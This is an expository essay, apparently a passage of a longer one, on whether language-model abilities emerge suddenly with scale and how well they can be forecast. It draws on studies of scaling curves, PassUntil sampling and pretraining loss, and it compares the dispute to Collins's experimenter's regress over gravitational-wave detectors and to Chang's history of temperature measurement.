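The statistical method makes a jump even harder to find. Sun and Wang fitted smooth curves to the scores and treated a model's architecture as a random effect. In its basic form, this adjustment moves a family's curve up or down but does not align families that improve at different sizes. A smooth curve also turns a step into a slope. The fitted curves were therefore continuous partly because of the method, although a steep rise shared by most models should still have been visible.

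Leaked test questions may also distort the leaderboard's scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) divides the models on the first version of the leaderboard, which has the same six benchmarks as Sun and Wang's smaller collection, into four periods. By the third period, extra training compute brought little or no gain on any benchmark except MMLU. The study concludes that the other tests were too old or that their questions had leaked into training data. Leaked questions raise the scores of small models, which flattens any curve that includes them. The collections also provide less independent evidence than their number of models suggests, because they include many fine-tuned versions of the same original models.

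Sun and Wang's data do not favour the metric explanation either. Most of these benchmarks use accuracy or exact match, the scores that are supposed to create jumps. If no jumps appear even under those scores, either the tests improve too gradually for the metric to matter or pooling has smoothed the jumps away. The study does count against the popular idea that an ability appears at the same number of parameters in every model, though Wei and colleagues had not claimed this.

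### From one training run to a range of sizes

The studies vary different things, so a jump in one of them can be consistent with a smooth curve in another.

| Study | What varies | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Loss, within three training runs | Whether an ability is absent above some loss |
| Zhao and colleagues | Seed, at each of several sizes | Whether sizes differ sharply once chance is averaged out |
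| Baherwani and colleagues | Training time, within single runs | Whether one model learns suddenly |
| Sun and Wang | Size, across unrelated models | Whether one threshold fits all models |

If models learn a skill suddenly during training, their final scores can jump from one model size to the next. Developers stop training after a set number of steps, and larger models tend to learn a given skill earlier. A model that is just large enough learns the skill before training ends, while a slightly smaller one would have needed more steps, so their final scores differ sharply.

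Random variation between training runs spreads this jump over a range of model sizes. Suppose that the typical time to learn a skill halves whenever the model doubles in size, and that individual runs take between half and twice the typical time. If the typical time for a model is twice the length of training, no run learns the skill before training ends. Every run learns it by then if the model is four times as large. Between these two sizes, the share of successful runs rises gradually.

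Whether a change counts as sharp depends on how closely the tested model sizes are spaced. The largest GPT-3 model is thirteen times the size of the next largest, so a change that happens over a fourfold increase in size could fall entirely between them. The gradual curves that Zhao and colleagues drew from closely spaced small models are therefore compatible with large jumps on most of the graphs published in 2022.

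*Data mixing can induce phase transitions in knowledge acquisition* (Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence about size. According to Berti and colleagues, Gu's team trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies and measured how much the models learned about the people described. The amount changed abruptly at a certain model size, and also at a certain proportion of biographies. Both changes were visible in the loss on separate test data, which is the metric the critics prefer. The experiment tested how models learn facts from a mixture the researchers designed, so it shows that such changes can happen, but not how many of the reported cases were of this kind.

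Repeated training runs also show one way in which emergence is unpredictable. If half the copies of a model learn a skill, a forecast based only on size can do no better than a coin toss at predicting whether the next copy will learn it. A continuous metric does not remove this uncertainty, because the copies also differ in their loss. The share of copies that succeed is still predictable from size, but developers who train only one large model never observe that share.

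## Can smooth measures predict when a model will pass a task?

Both sides of the dispute can accept forecasting as a test, whichever score they prefer. Wei said that a smoother surrogate metric would matter if it could predict the score people care about, and Schaeffer and colleagues recommended continuous metrics for forecasting. Researchers test this by measuring small models, extending the trend to a larger model, and comparing the prediction with the larger model's pass-or-fail score.

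In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had used the results of much smaller models to predict how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems. Hu, Liu and colleagues pointed out in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) that OpenAI had not fully disclosed its method and still considered some abilities unpredictable. They tried to make the same kind of forecast with models they trained themselves.

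### Sampling until a model succeeds

Small models fail so often that an ordinary test may record no correct answers at all. The "mirage" paper's remedy was to add more questions. Hu and colleagues instead put the same question to a model again and again, a method they call PassUntil. A program draws an answer at random according to the model's probabilities, checks it, and repeats until r answers have passed. If this takes K attempts, the estimate is:

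success rate ≈ r / K

The researchers usually sampled answers to each question until one or two were correct, and stopped after about 100,000 attempts if that didn't happen. If the second correct answer comes on attempt 40,000, the estimated success rate is 2 in 40,000, or 0.005 percent. In a trial with four small models and two BIG-bench tasks, most questions were solvable within 10,000 attempts.

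Hu and colleagues objected that smoother metrics leave the rise in exact match unexplained. Their method, PassUntil, keeps the pass-or-fail standard rather than replacing it with a surrogate metric, and measures the pass rate more finely. It needs tasks on which guessing almost never works, because lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions would hide the tiny improvements they were looking for.

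To extend the trend, they used the exact-match formula from the "mirage" paper, which can be written with two positive constants, c and α:

score = exp(−c·N^(−α))

Taking the logarithm, changing the sign and taking the logarithm again gives a straight line in log N:

log(−log(score)) = log c − α·log N

Scores of 0.001 percent and 10 percent can both help to determine the same line, although only the second is visibly above zero on an ordinary graph.

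Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on computer code and the other on code mixed with general text. They fitted lines to the results of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the scores of the largest. They made one forecast from the average score on each test and another by fitting a separate line to each question, since models may have nearly solved the easy questions when they have barely begun to improve on the hard ones.

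Some questions were too hard for the small models even with many attempts, so the researchers used the loss on the reference answer instead. They used easier questions to learn how loss relates to success rate, extrapolated each hard question's loss to the largest model, and converted the result into a success rate. This is close to the procedure Wei had outlined. Hu and colleagues stress that the conversion has to be based on measured success rates, because a loss of 1.0 does not by itself correspond to any particular accuracy.

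| Test and training data | Actual score | Forecast from averages | Forecast by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, code and text | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding, code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems, and the other two tests come from BIG-bench. The first question-by-question forecast was off by 0.05 percent of the actual score, the figure Hu and colleagues give in their abstract. The others were off by 2.9, 1.7 and 19 percent. On Emoji Movie, the cruder forecast from averages was closer.

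The 0.05 percent must be partly luck. A rate estimated from one or two successes is commonly off by half or more, and averaging over 164 problems still leaves an error of several percent. The estimates also tend to be too high, because a lucky early success raises them a lot. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, estimates with r = 1 average about 7 in 1,000, and estimates with r = 2 about 2 in 1,000. Hu and colleagues appear to have measured the largest model in the same way, so some of this bias should cancel.

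The forecasts also extended only to a model 1.6 times the size of the next largest, whereas the largest GPT-3 model was thirteen times the size of the one before it. The highest score in the table is 6 percent, so none of these models had passed a task in the everyday sense. The researchers predicted growth from tiny success rates to small ones, before the steep part of the curve. Within that range, though, the results count against Wei's claim that the flat part of a curve doesn't help predict the rise. Hu and colleagues predicted the largest model's score on Date Understanding to within 2 percent, even though a test with a hundred questions would probably have given that model zero.

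### Tasks that speed up

Hu and colleagues also tested their models on eight BIG-bench tasks whose worked examples follow patterns deliberately unlike ordinary text. On five of them, the line bent downwards, which means that α grew with model size. Hu and colleagues call this accelerated emergence. Extending a straight line from the small models would have predicted too low a score for the large ones. On the other three tasks, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, so part of the curve is missing.

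GPT-3's three-digit additions fit the definition too, since their exponent rose steeply at around 7 billion parameters.

Researchers had often suggested that abilities emerge because a task has many steps that must all succeed. Hu and colleagues proved that, if the success rate of each step follows the formula, adding steps bends the line the other way. With every step required, the success rates multiply, so the values of −log(success) add up:

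−log(score) = c₁·N^(−α₁) + c₂·N^(−α₂) + …

As N grows, the terms with large exponents shrink fastest. The slowest-improving step soon makes up most of the sum, which then shrinks at about that step's rate. In the example below, −log(success) is 10/N for a fast-improving step and 1/N^0.2 for a slow one, where N = 1 for the smallest model. The last column shows the exponent a researcher would calculate from the combined scores in that row and the row above.

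| Relative size | Fast step | Slow step | Both steps | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | 37% | 0.002% | |
| 10 | 37% | 53% | 20% | 0.83 |
| 100 | 90% | 67% | 61% | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 78% | 77% | 0.28 |

This does not refute Barak's argument about tasks with many steps. The combined score still rises from almost zero to 61 percent, which would look like a jump on an ordinary graph. The proof concerns only the acceleration in that rise, which the standard formula can't produce. It also assumes that each step follows that formula, which nobody has checked for these tasks.

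Hu and colleagues proposed instead that a model may contain several circuits, parts of the network that can each solve the task in a different way. Suppose one circuit improves slowly and another starts out worse but improves quickly. The score follows the slow circuit until the fast one overtakes it, so the line bends downwards. A formula with two circuits fitted the results better than a straight line, but this was to be expected because the formula has four adjustable numbers and the line has two. The researchers themselves call their check superficial. If they are right, the scores of small models may not show that a faster improvement is coming, because the second circuit affects the score only once it is good enough.

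Differences in difficulty could produce the same bend without any second circuit. If −log(success) were 1/N on half of a test's questions and 100/N on the other half, every question would have an exponent of 1. At relative sizes of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, the average score would be 18, 45, 68 and 95 percent. The exponents calculated from these averages between successive sizes would be 0.33, 0.31 and 0.90, so the test as a whole would seem to accelerate even though no single question did. Hu and colleagues fitted only averages on these eight tasks, reasoning that questions written to test one skill may not differ much in difficulty. With 20 questions per task, they could have fitted each question separately, as they did for HumanEval.

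### From probability to accuracy

PassUntil leaves out multiple-choice tests, which make up much of the disputed evidence. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for the point at which these tests become hard to predict. The team included all three researchers who wrote the "mirage" paper. Using five model families and twelve benchmarks, they calculated the correlation between training compute and the score on each question. A correlation of 1 means the score always rises with compute, and 0 means there is no such relationship.

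The researchers began with the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct option, out of everything it could write next. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, this had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90 percent of the questions. Converting the logarithm back to a probability keeps the models in the same order, so rank correlations stay the same.

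The next step is to divide the probability of the correct option by the total probability of all the listed options, because the test does not count other text the model might have written. After this normalisation, about 40 percent of the questions still had a correlation above 0.75. Scoring by accuracy (here, multiple choice grade) reduced the share further. The other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

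The cause is the wrong options. An invented example shows how they can reverse the result:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 2% | 6% |
| Probabilities of the wrong options | 1%, 1%, 1% | 9%, 2%, 1% |
| Correct option after normalising | 40% | 33% |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.48 | 0.71 |

The larger model gives the correct option a probability of 6 percent, three times what the smaller model gave it, but it makes one wrong option nine times as likely. A forecaster who predicted the 6 percent perfectly would still get the accuracy wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues found that correct and incorrect options usually gain probability together as compute increases, as Wei and colleagues had seen in LaMDA. But for any given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones could vary by several orders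 of magnitude.

The Brier score does not solve this problem. It is continuous, but it is calculated from the normalised probabilities, so it also depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong options. In 2023, the "mirage" paper used the Brier score to make LaMDA's jumps disappear. In later work on ARC Challenge, however, the score correlated with compute only about as well as the normalised probability did. A metric can therefore remove a jump without making the score predictable.

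Averaging over many questions may not make accuracy easier to predict. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the effect on accuracy depends on whether either was close to becoming more likely than the correct one, so the shifts don't simply cancel out. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest predicting the probability of every wrong option on every question, but they did not try this and leave open whether it would work.

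The study measured correlations and did not test any forecasts. For accuracy, the 0.75 cutoff is also stricter than it seems. If every model below a certain size gets a question wrong and every larger model gets it right, size fully determines the result, yet the rank correlation exceeds 0.75 only if the switch falls in the middle half of the models tested. Some of the final drop therefore comes from how rank correlation handles right-or-wrong scores. The earlier drop, from 90 to 40 percent, does not have this problem, because normalised probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1.

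Whole benchmarks may also be easier to predict than single questions. Schaeffer and colleagues cite Gadre and others, who found clearer trends across dozens of combined benchmarks than on individual tasks. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted smooth curves to average accuracy on twelve benchmarks. But a smooth average can hide large errors on the task a developer is worried about. And if Du and colleagues are right that MMLU accuracy stays near chance until a model's loss falls below a certain level, forecasters can't predict the rise from the accuracy of models above that level.

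### When the loss falls faster

Forecasts of this kind assume that the loss follows a steady trend. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published data in which the trend appeared to break (Pachocki, 2026). *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposed that developers use log-perplexity, another name for cross-entropy loss, to compare progress and agree on safety standards. The post gave the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of code from the company's own software, measured before any later training.

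*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the correct next token.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and METR's range is roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site.

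The horizontal axis here shows dates rather than scale, so the kink in the loss does not necessarily count against the critics of emergence. A scaling law describes models that share a design, a training method and a body of text, and differ only in scale. The models in OpenAI's series differ in all of these. Their loss can suddenly start to fall faster because the company spent more on training or found better data, even if the loss of each generation falls smoothly as compute increases.

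The same smooth law can produce a yearly fall in loss of either 0.022 or 0.156, depending on how fast compute grows. Suppose that loss falls with compute at the rate Kaplan and colleagues measured for general text, with an exponent of 0.050. By a rough calculation, near a loss of 0.9, compute would have to grow about 1.6-fold a year for the smaller fall and about 45-fold for the larger one. The exponent for OpenAI's code may be quite different.

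Better data and training methods can replace some of the compute needed to train a model. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of the public datasets and training recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, together they have the same effect as using about 44 times as much compute. They judged the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss can't be compared fairly between models trained on different text.

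In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI's break occurred because the company had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then caught up. The break coincides with a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, which OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw presents the catch-up in pretraining as the leading explanation, not as an established fact.

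Anthropic's data fit that account fairly well. In December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presented the loss curve of Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer. Techkoll reports that METR thought Anthropic's loss had also fallen faster in 2026, but that the speedup was less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so one can compare the shapes of the curves but not their levels.

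Part of the break could also come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for GPT-4o's new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens, each token would carry more information, and a loss of 0.91 would appear as 0.96 even if the model were no worse. That would cancel out about two years of progress at the slower rate and make the curve before 2026 look too flat. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspected an artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

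Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asked for a plot against training compute. This would show whether extra compute explains the break, but it would still mix changes in scale with changes in data and method. To find out whether loss itself bends as models grow, a developer would have to train a series of models of different sizes with one recipe. Hu and colleagues did this, and the losses of both their series followed the scaling law up to 2.4 billion parameters. A bend within such a series would be much more damaging to forecasts, because the developer's predictions from the small models would be wrong for the large one even though only scale had changed.

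### Equal loss, different abilities

Even a perfect forecast of the loss would leave out much of what a model can do. After pretraining a model on text, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers, and the published losses do not reflect this stage. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o3, a later model trained to reason at length. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149 on a capability index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI puts the normal pace of the best models at 16.6 points a year, so the 22-point gap is more than a year of progress.

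Kaplan writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that one of its limits is missing the effects of reinforcement learning. This hardly affects most of the forecasts above, because Hu and colleagues tested their models straight after pretraining. It matters a great deal for the models people now use, which are usually also trained with reinforcement learning.

The break in OpenAI's loss provides an unplanned test of the connection between loss and scores. By the exact-match formula, a fall of 0.022 in the loss per token multiplies the score on a twenty-token answer by about 1.6, while a fall of 0.156 multiplies it by about 23. If scores depended mainly on this loss, they should have accelerated too, but METR found no break at that time in Epoch's index or in its own. Techkoll reports that three METR researchers hypothesized in December 2026 that models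 also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, and that progress in this can raise scores while the loss stays much the same. An index that combines many tests could also respond slowly to improvements on a few of them.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much the loss leaves out. For 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he predicted each model's score on Epoch's index from its release date and the loss of the model it was built on. Together these explained 90 percent of the variation. But among models with the same loss, the index still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the pace of the best open models. Loss was a useful predictor, but predictions based on it alone would have underestimated new models by more each year.

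Ivanov corrected the losses for differences between tokenizers and got similar results with code, web text and other material. This weakens one of Ord's objections to OpenAI's chart, that newer models look better because developers now train them on more code. But Ivanov fitted the formula to all 19 models and held none back to test it, so the 90 percent measures how well the formula fits known results, which is easier than predicting the next model's results. Ivanov also doubts whether the trend would hold for the leading companies' closed models.

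A capability index averages over many tasks, but people who worry about a dangerous ability want to know when that particular ability will appear. In a comment quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's loss scale. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities once the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news. That forecast doesn't specify a task or score, so it will be hard to tell whether it was right.

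## What is the experimenter's regress?

The dispute over emergent abilities may be a case of the experimenter's regress, a circular problem that the sociologist Harry Collins described in physics in *Changing Order* (1985). Scientists trust a result if the apparatus that produced it works. But with a new kind of apparatus, they may only be able to tell whether it works by checking whether it gives the right result. If they disagree about the right result, they will also disagree about which apparatus works.

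Collins found his main example in the search for gravitational waves. In *The book, the author, the community and expertise*, Collins (2016) recalls going from laboratory to laboratory for eight interviews in 1972, at the peak of the controversy, and 14 more in 1975 and 1976.

### Weber's detector

Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts gravitational waves, which very slightly stretch and squeeze whatever they pass through. Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, tried to detect them with a large aluminium bar. A passing wave should make the bar vibrate, and crystals attached to the bar would turn the vibration into an electrical signal. To shut out other disturbances, Weber kept the bar in a vacuum, suspended it by wire, and used layers of lead and rubber.

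Heat also makes a bar vibrate, so the bar's signal has peaks even when no wave passes. Weber compared two bars placed far apart, because a wave should produce a peak in both at once, while noise would do so only by chance. To estimate how many peaks coincided by chance, he shifted one record in time against the other and counted again. Suppose the shifted records coincide 100 times on average and the unshifted ones 130 times. Chance typically moves such a count by about 10, so the excess is three standard deviations.

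In 1969 Weber reported about seven peaks a day, according to Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, a set of notes on Collins's chapter. This was about a thousand times the rate physicists expected from general relativity, as Franklin (2010) explains in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*. But Weber found that the peaks followed a 24-hour cycle that matched the direction of the centre of the galaxy, which made other physicists take him seriously. The cycle later disappeared from his data. It should have been 12 hours long anyway, because the Earth does not block gravitational waves.

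Six other groups looked for the waves and found none. Weber criticised all six experiments, and Feiten notes that some of Weber's critics also found fault with five of them. So people who thought Weber was wrong did not agree on which experiments had shown it.

To tell which detectors are good, a physicist has to know whether they should be registering gravitational waves. That depends on whether strong enough waves are reaching the Earth, and the physicist needs a good detector to find that out.

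### Why a laser is different

Collins had also studied scientists who were trying to copy a type of gas laser, the TEA laser. One of them, Harrison, had experience with such lasers and knew the experts, but still had great difficulty building two of his own. Collins found that scientists learned to build the laser only through personal contact with someone who had already built one, and that even this contact was not always enough (Zuppone, 2018, *The Experimenters' Regress*). They could not tell whether they had acquired the skill until they switched the laser on.

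Everyone accepted vaporising concrete as the test of a working laser, so there was nothing to argue about once the laser was switched on. The philosopher Allan Franklin objects, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, that an experiment with such an obvious test gives no support to the regress.

That is true of the regress as a whole, but the laser case supports one step of it by showing that written instructions do not guarantee a competent experiment. It also shows that the regress does not arise when people agree in advance what success looks like.

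### The argument in steps

Collins's argument can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. An experiment counts against an earlier result only if the experimenters did it competently.
2. Competence depends on skills that nobody can fully write down, so following the instructions does not guarantee it.
3. The only sign of competence is that the experiment gives the right result.
4. When scientists dispute whether a phenomenon exists, they disagree about what the right result is.
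5. Therefore they cannot agree on which experiments were competent, and repeating the experiment cannot settle the dispute.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Collins had already argued in *The Seven Sexes* (1975) that getting the right result is the only direct measure of whether someone has exercised a skill properly.

Zuppone points out that the name "regress" covers two problems. One is a circle, in which judging a detector to be good depends on judging its result to be correct, and vice versa. The other is an endless series, in which a second experiment tests the first, a third tests the second, and so on. She argues that the series is a problem only if the circle is, since a scientist who could recognise a good experiment in some other way would not need to keep testing.

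By 1975 nearly all physicists had concluded that Weber had not detected gravitational waves, and the dispute ended. Collins concluded that the scientists had settled it through social negotiation, in which their careers, reputations and other interests helped decide whose results counted. He argued that no formal rule had settled it, because none could determine which experiments were competent.

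The second conclusion does not follow from the first. Doctors often reach a well-supported diagnosis without a formula, by weighing symptoms and test results. Physicists could have weighed the evidence about Weber in the same way.

Collins based the second conclusion on interviews in which scientists told him that they judged the experiments partly by the experimenter's personality, the prestige of the university, whether the person worked in industry, and even nationality. Feiten objects that people can use such criteria even when scientific ones exist. Some of the reasons on Collins's list are also ordinary evidence of skill. An experimenter's history of failures, for example, helps others judge how far to trust the next result, though nationality helps very little.

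According to Collins (1981), in *Son of Seven Sexes*, the critics' negative results were ambiguous, because a failure to find waves could mean that there were none or that the experimenter lacked skill. The physicist Richard Garwin was the first to publish an unequivocal rejection, and others followed. A member of one critical group told Collins that an ordinary paper reporting no waves would have "sunk without trace".

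This is good evidence that forceful writing helped close the debate. It does not show that the results were weak, because even a strong result can go unnoticed if its authors present it timidly.

### Franklin's reply

Franklin answered Collins in 1994. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which Franklin wrote with Slobodan Perović, repeats his main points. It accepts Collins's first conclusion, agreeing that physicists applied no formal rules, but denies his second, maintaining that they had good reasons to reject Weber's results.

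One reason was calibration. The critics sent artificial pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them. Weber's method of analysis missed such pulses, whether he or the critics used it. If a detector registers an artificial pulse, it is sensitive to at least that kind of disturbance, whether or not gravitational waves exist. Calibration therefore seems to provide the kind of sign of competence that the third premise rules out.

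The critics also checked whether their analysis could have missed any waves. They used a linear algorithm to pick out pulses, while Weber preferred a nonlinear one. When they applied a nonlinear algorithm to their own data, they still found no waves. The groups exchanged data and programs and confirmed each other's results.

Franklin gives weight to this agreement, as the philosopher Ian Hacking had in his argument about microscopes. Biologists see the same dots in cells through microscopes that work on quite different physical principles, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if each produced the same false image.

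Agreement is weaker evidence if the instruments share a source of error. Zuppone describes four experiments on neutrinos, tiny particles that reach us from the Sun. The experiments agreed but were still misleading, because they all relied on the assumption that neutrinos do not change type on the way. Weber's critics mostly used bars modelled on his, so the bars could all have been insensitive for the same reason, though calibration makes this less likely.

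Collins also noted that a second experiment that confirms a result is more convincing when its apparatus is different, while one that fails to confirm it is more convincing when the apparatus is the same, because otherwise people can blame the difference. Two of the critics, Kafka and Schnupp, made their experiment as similar to Weber's as they could and found no hint of a signal. They published this in 1978, about three years after most physicists had made up their minds.

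Franklin's other reasons concern mistakes in Weber's analysis. Weber admitted that a programming error had produced false coincidences between his detectors. He also reported coincidences between two records that were actually made four hours apart. A gravitational wave travels at the speed of light and crosses the Earth in about a twentieth of a second, so it cannot cause peaks four hours apart.

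This last mistake damages the third premise more than calibration does. Weber's method had found a signal where there could not be one, and anyone can recognise that as a sign of bad work without knowing whether gravitational waves exist. It does not show that the critics' detectors were sensitive enough, or that all of Weber's coincidences were spurious.

Critics also accused Weber of choosing whichever peak threshold gave the largest excess. Garwin and his colleague James Levine showed in a computer simulation that this could create an apparent signal. Weber denied the charge, and in 1976 he published results for a range of thresholds, in which the excess ranged from two to just over four standard deviations. Franklin reports that nobody tried to answer this defence. This fits Collins's account better than Franklin's, because physicists had stopped weighing Weber's evidence by then, though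 they may have been right to work on other things.

### Is the artificial signal similar enough?

Collins replied that calibration also depends on a judgement, namely that the artificial signal affects the detector in nearly the same way as the unknown one. Usually this is too obvious to mention, but in a controversy someone can question it. One researcher did, arguing that an electrostatic pulse pushes one end of the bar while a gravitational wave acts on all of it.

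That researcher tried using the gravity of a small rotating bar instead. Collins notes that Weber could have rejected this too, because the changing pull of a nearby object is not a wave from space. Collins thinks Weber weakened his case by accepting electrostatic calibration at all, because doing so left him fewer ways to interpret the results. In Collins's view, this restriction broke the circle more than the calibration itself did.

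Weber conceded that the linear algorithm was better at detecting short pulses, and concluded that real gravitational waves must come in longer ones. He also argued that a single large disturbance could cross his threshold several times under the nonlinear algorithm, producing more coincidences. Levine answered that noise would be multiplied in the same way, so the signal would be no easier to see.

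Weber had also suggested that a wave might release energy stored in the bar, making the detector more sensitive than anyone had calculated. The physicist Ronald Drever and his colleagues tested this by applying pulses to their bar that were too small to detect. In two months, none became detectable. Drever also searched for longer pulses and found none.

So Collins is right that Weber could always reject a calibration. But each rejection committed him to another claim about the waves or the bar, and other physicists could test many of those claims. As the tested claims failed, it became more reasonable to conclude that Weber was wrong, even though no rule determined when everyone had to agree.

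Franklin and Collins may disagree less than it seems. Collins says he never argued that Weber's critics were irrational or that replication is impossible. Franklin concedes that the case is unusual, because in most experiments the artificial signal is clearly adequate. They still disagree about whether the physicists' reasons are enough to explain why the physicists reached agreement.

On 11 February 2016, physicists announced that they had detected gravitational waves with instruments far more sensitive than Weber's. This did not vindicate Weber, who had claimed that waves strong enough to move his bars arrived several times a day. In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, Collins (2016) asks why nobody in the mainstream doubts the new detection. He thinks a sociologist can't answer that the waves are real this time, because that is the belief the sociologist wants to explain.

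### The problem of the criterion

Godin and Gingras (2002), in *The experimenters' regress*, argue that Collins had rediscovered an ancient problem. The Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus asked how people could settle whether a standard, or criterion, of truth exists. They would need a standard that they already accept, but they are arguing about whether there is one.

Someone who proposes a standard can support it with a second standard, which then needs a third. They can also support it by the results it gives, which is circular, or assume it without support. Sextus called the circular case the reciprocal mode. In his description, quoted in *Agrippan Pyrrhonism and the Challenge of Disagreement*, when two claims each depend on the other for support, we can establish neither and should suspend judgement about both. Collins's circle has this form, where one claim is that the detector works and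 the other is that its result is correct.

Godin and Gingras offer mitigated scepticism as a solution to the regress: the view that certainty is out of reach, but people can still have good reasons to prefer one claim to another. On this view, scientists reach agreement by argument, without a standard that is beyond doubt.

Collins replied that the ancient versions came before anyone had thought of controlled experiments. Controls help scientists rule out other causes, but someone still has to judge whether the controls worked, so the old problem remains.

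The comparison limits what the regress can explain. A sceptic could question the laser too, by asking how we know the concrete has really vaporised. If every test faces this problem in principle, it cannot explain why physicists argued for years about Weber's bars and not at all about lasers. The difference is that they had an agreed example of a working laser but none of a gravitational wave.

### Checking a thermometer without a thermometer

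The historian and philosopher Hasok Chang found a similar circularity in a science that now seems secure. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), he asks how anyone could have known that a thermometer was accurate before reliable thermometers existed.

A simple thermometer has the liquid's height in melting ice marked as 0 and its height in boiling water marked as 100, with the distance between the marks divided into equal steps. The readings in between are correct only if the liquid expands by the same amount for every degree. NYU's lecture notes on Chang's *Inventing Temperature* include his comparison of three liquids. Each row shows what the three thermometers read at the same temperature.

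| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Thermometers filled with different liquids agree at 0 and 100 only because their makers calibrated them at those two points. To find out which is right in between, one would have to measure how each liquid expands as the temperature rises, and that requires a thermometer already known to be right.

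Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, from the Greek word for law. A scientist wants to know a quantity X, such as temperature, but can observe only another quantity Y, such as the height of a liquid. The scientist uses a law, X = f(Y), to calculate X from Y. Testing that law requires values of X measured independently, but the scientist can't get any values of X without the law.

Theory did not easily solve this problem. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains that a gas that behaves ideally would make a good thermometer, but knowing that a gas behaves ideally seems to require a trustworthy thermometer.

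In the nineteenth century, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault made progress by testing only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely. If two instruments give different readings of the same temperature, at least one of them is wrong, and we can tell this without knowing the true temperature. But the test can only rule instruments out, because thermometers that agree could all be wrong in the same way.

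Scientists had even less basis for checking measurements at temperatures too high for mercury. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured furnace heat by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics preferred other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. According to the NYU notes, Chang argues that each of these methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other. Weber's critics were in a better position because they had calibration as well as agreement.

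### Improving a standard step by step

Chang calls his solution epistemic iteration. The HPS Podcast summarises it as starting from an imperfect position and using the results of inquiry to correct it. People first judged temperature by touch. The liquid in a glass tube rose and fell in rough agreement with what they felt, which gave them a reason to trust the tube. They then learned from the tube that touch can mislead, since the same lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold.

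The word "iteration" comes from mathematics. One way to find the square root of 2 is to start with a guess, divide 2 by it, and average the guess and the result. Repeating these steps from a poor first guess of 1 corrects it to 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142.

Scientists can't check a temperature scale the way one can check a square root by squaring it, so they have to judge improvement in other ways, such as whether a new scale is more consistent, more precise or usable over a wider range. Chang's account therefore supports Collins's view that measurement has no unquestionable starting point, but it also shows how people can improve a standard for good reasons without one.

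The process needs some initial agreement, however. Early users of thermometers could agree that boiling water is hotter than ice. Physicists in 1972 had no event they all accepted as a gravitational wave, so they could not use one to correct their detectors.

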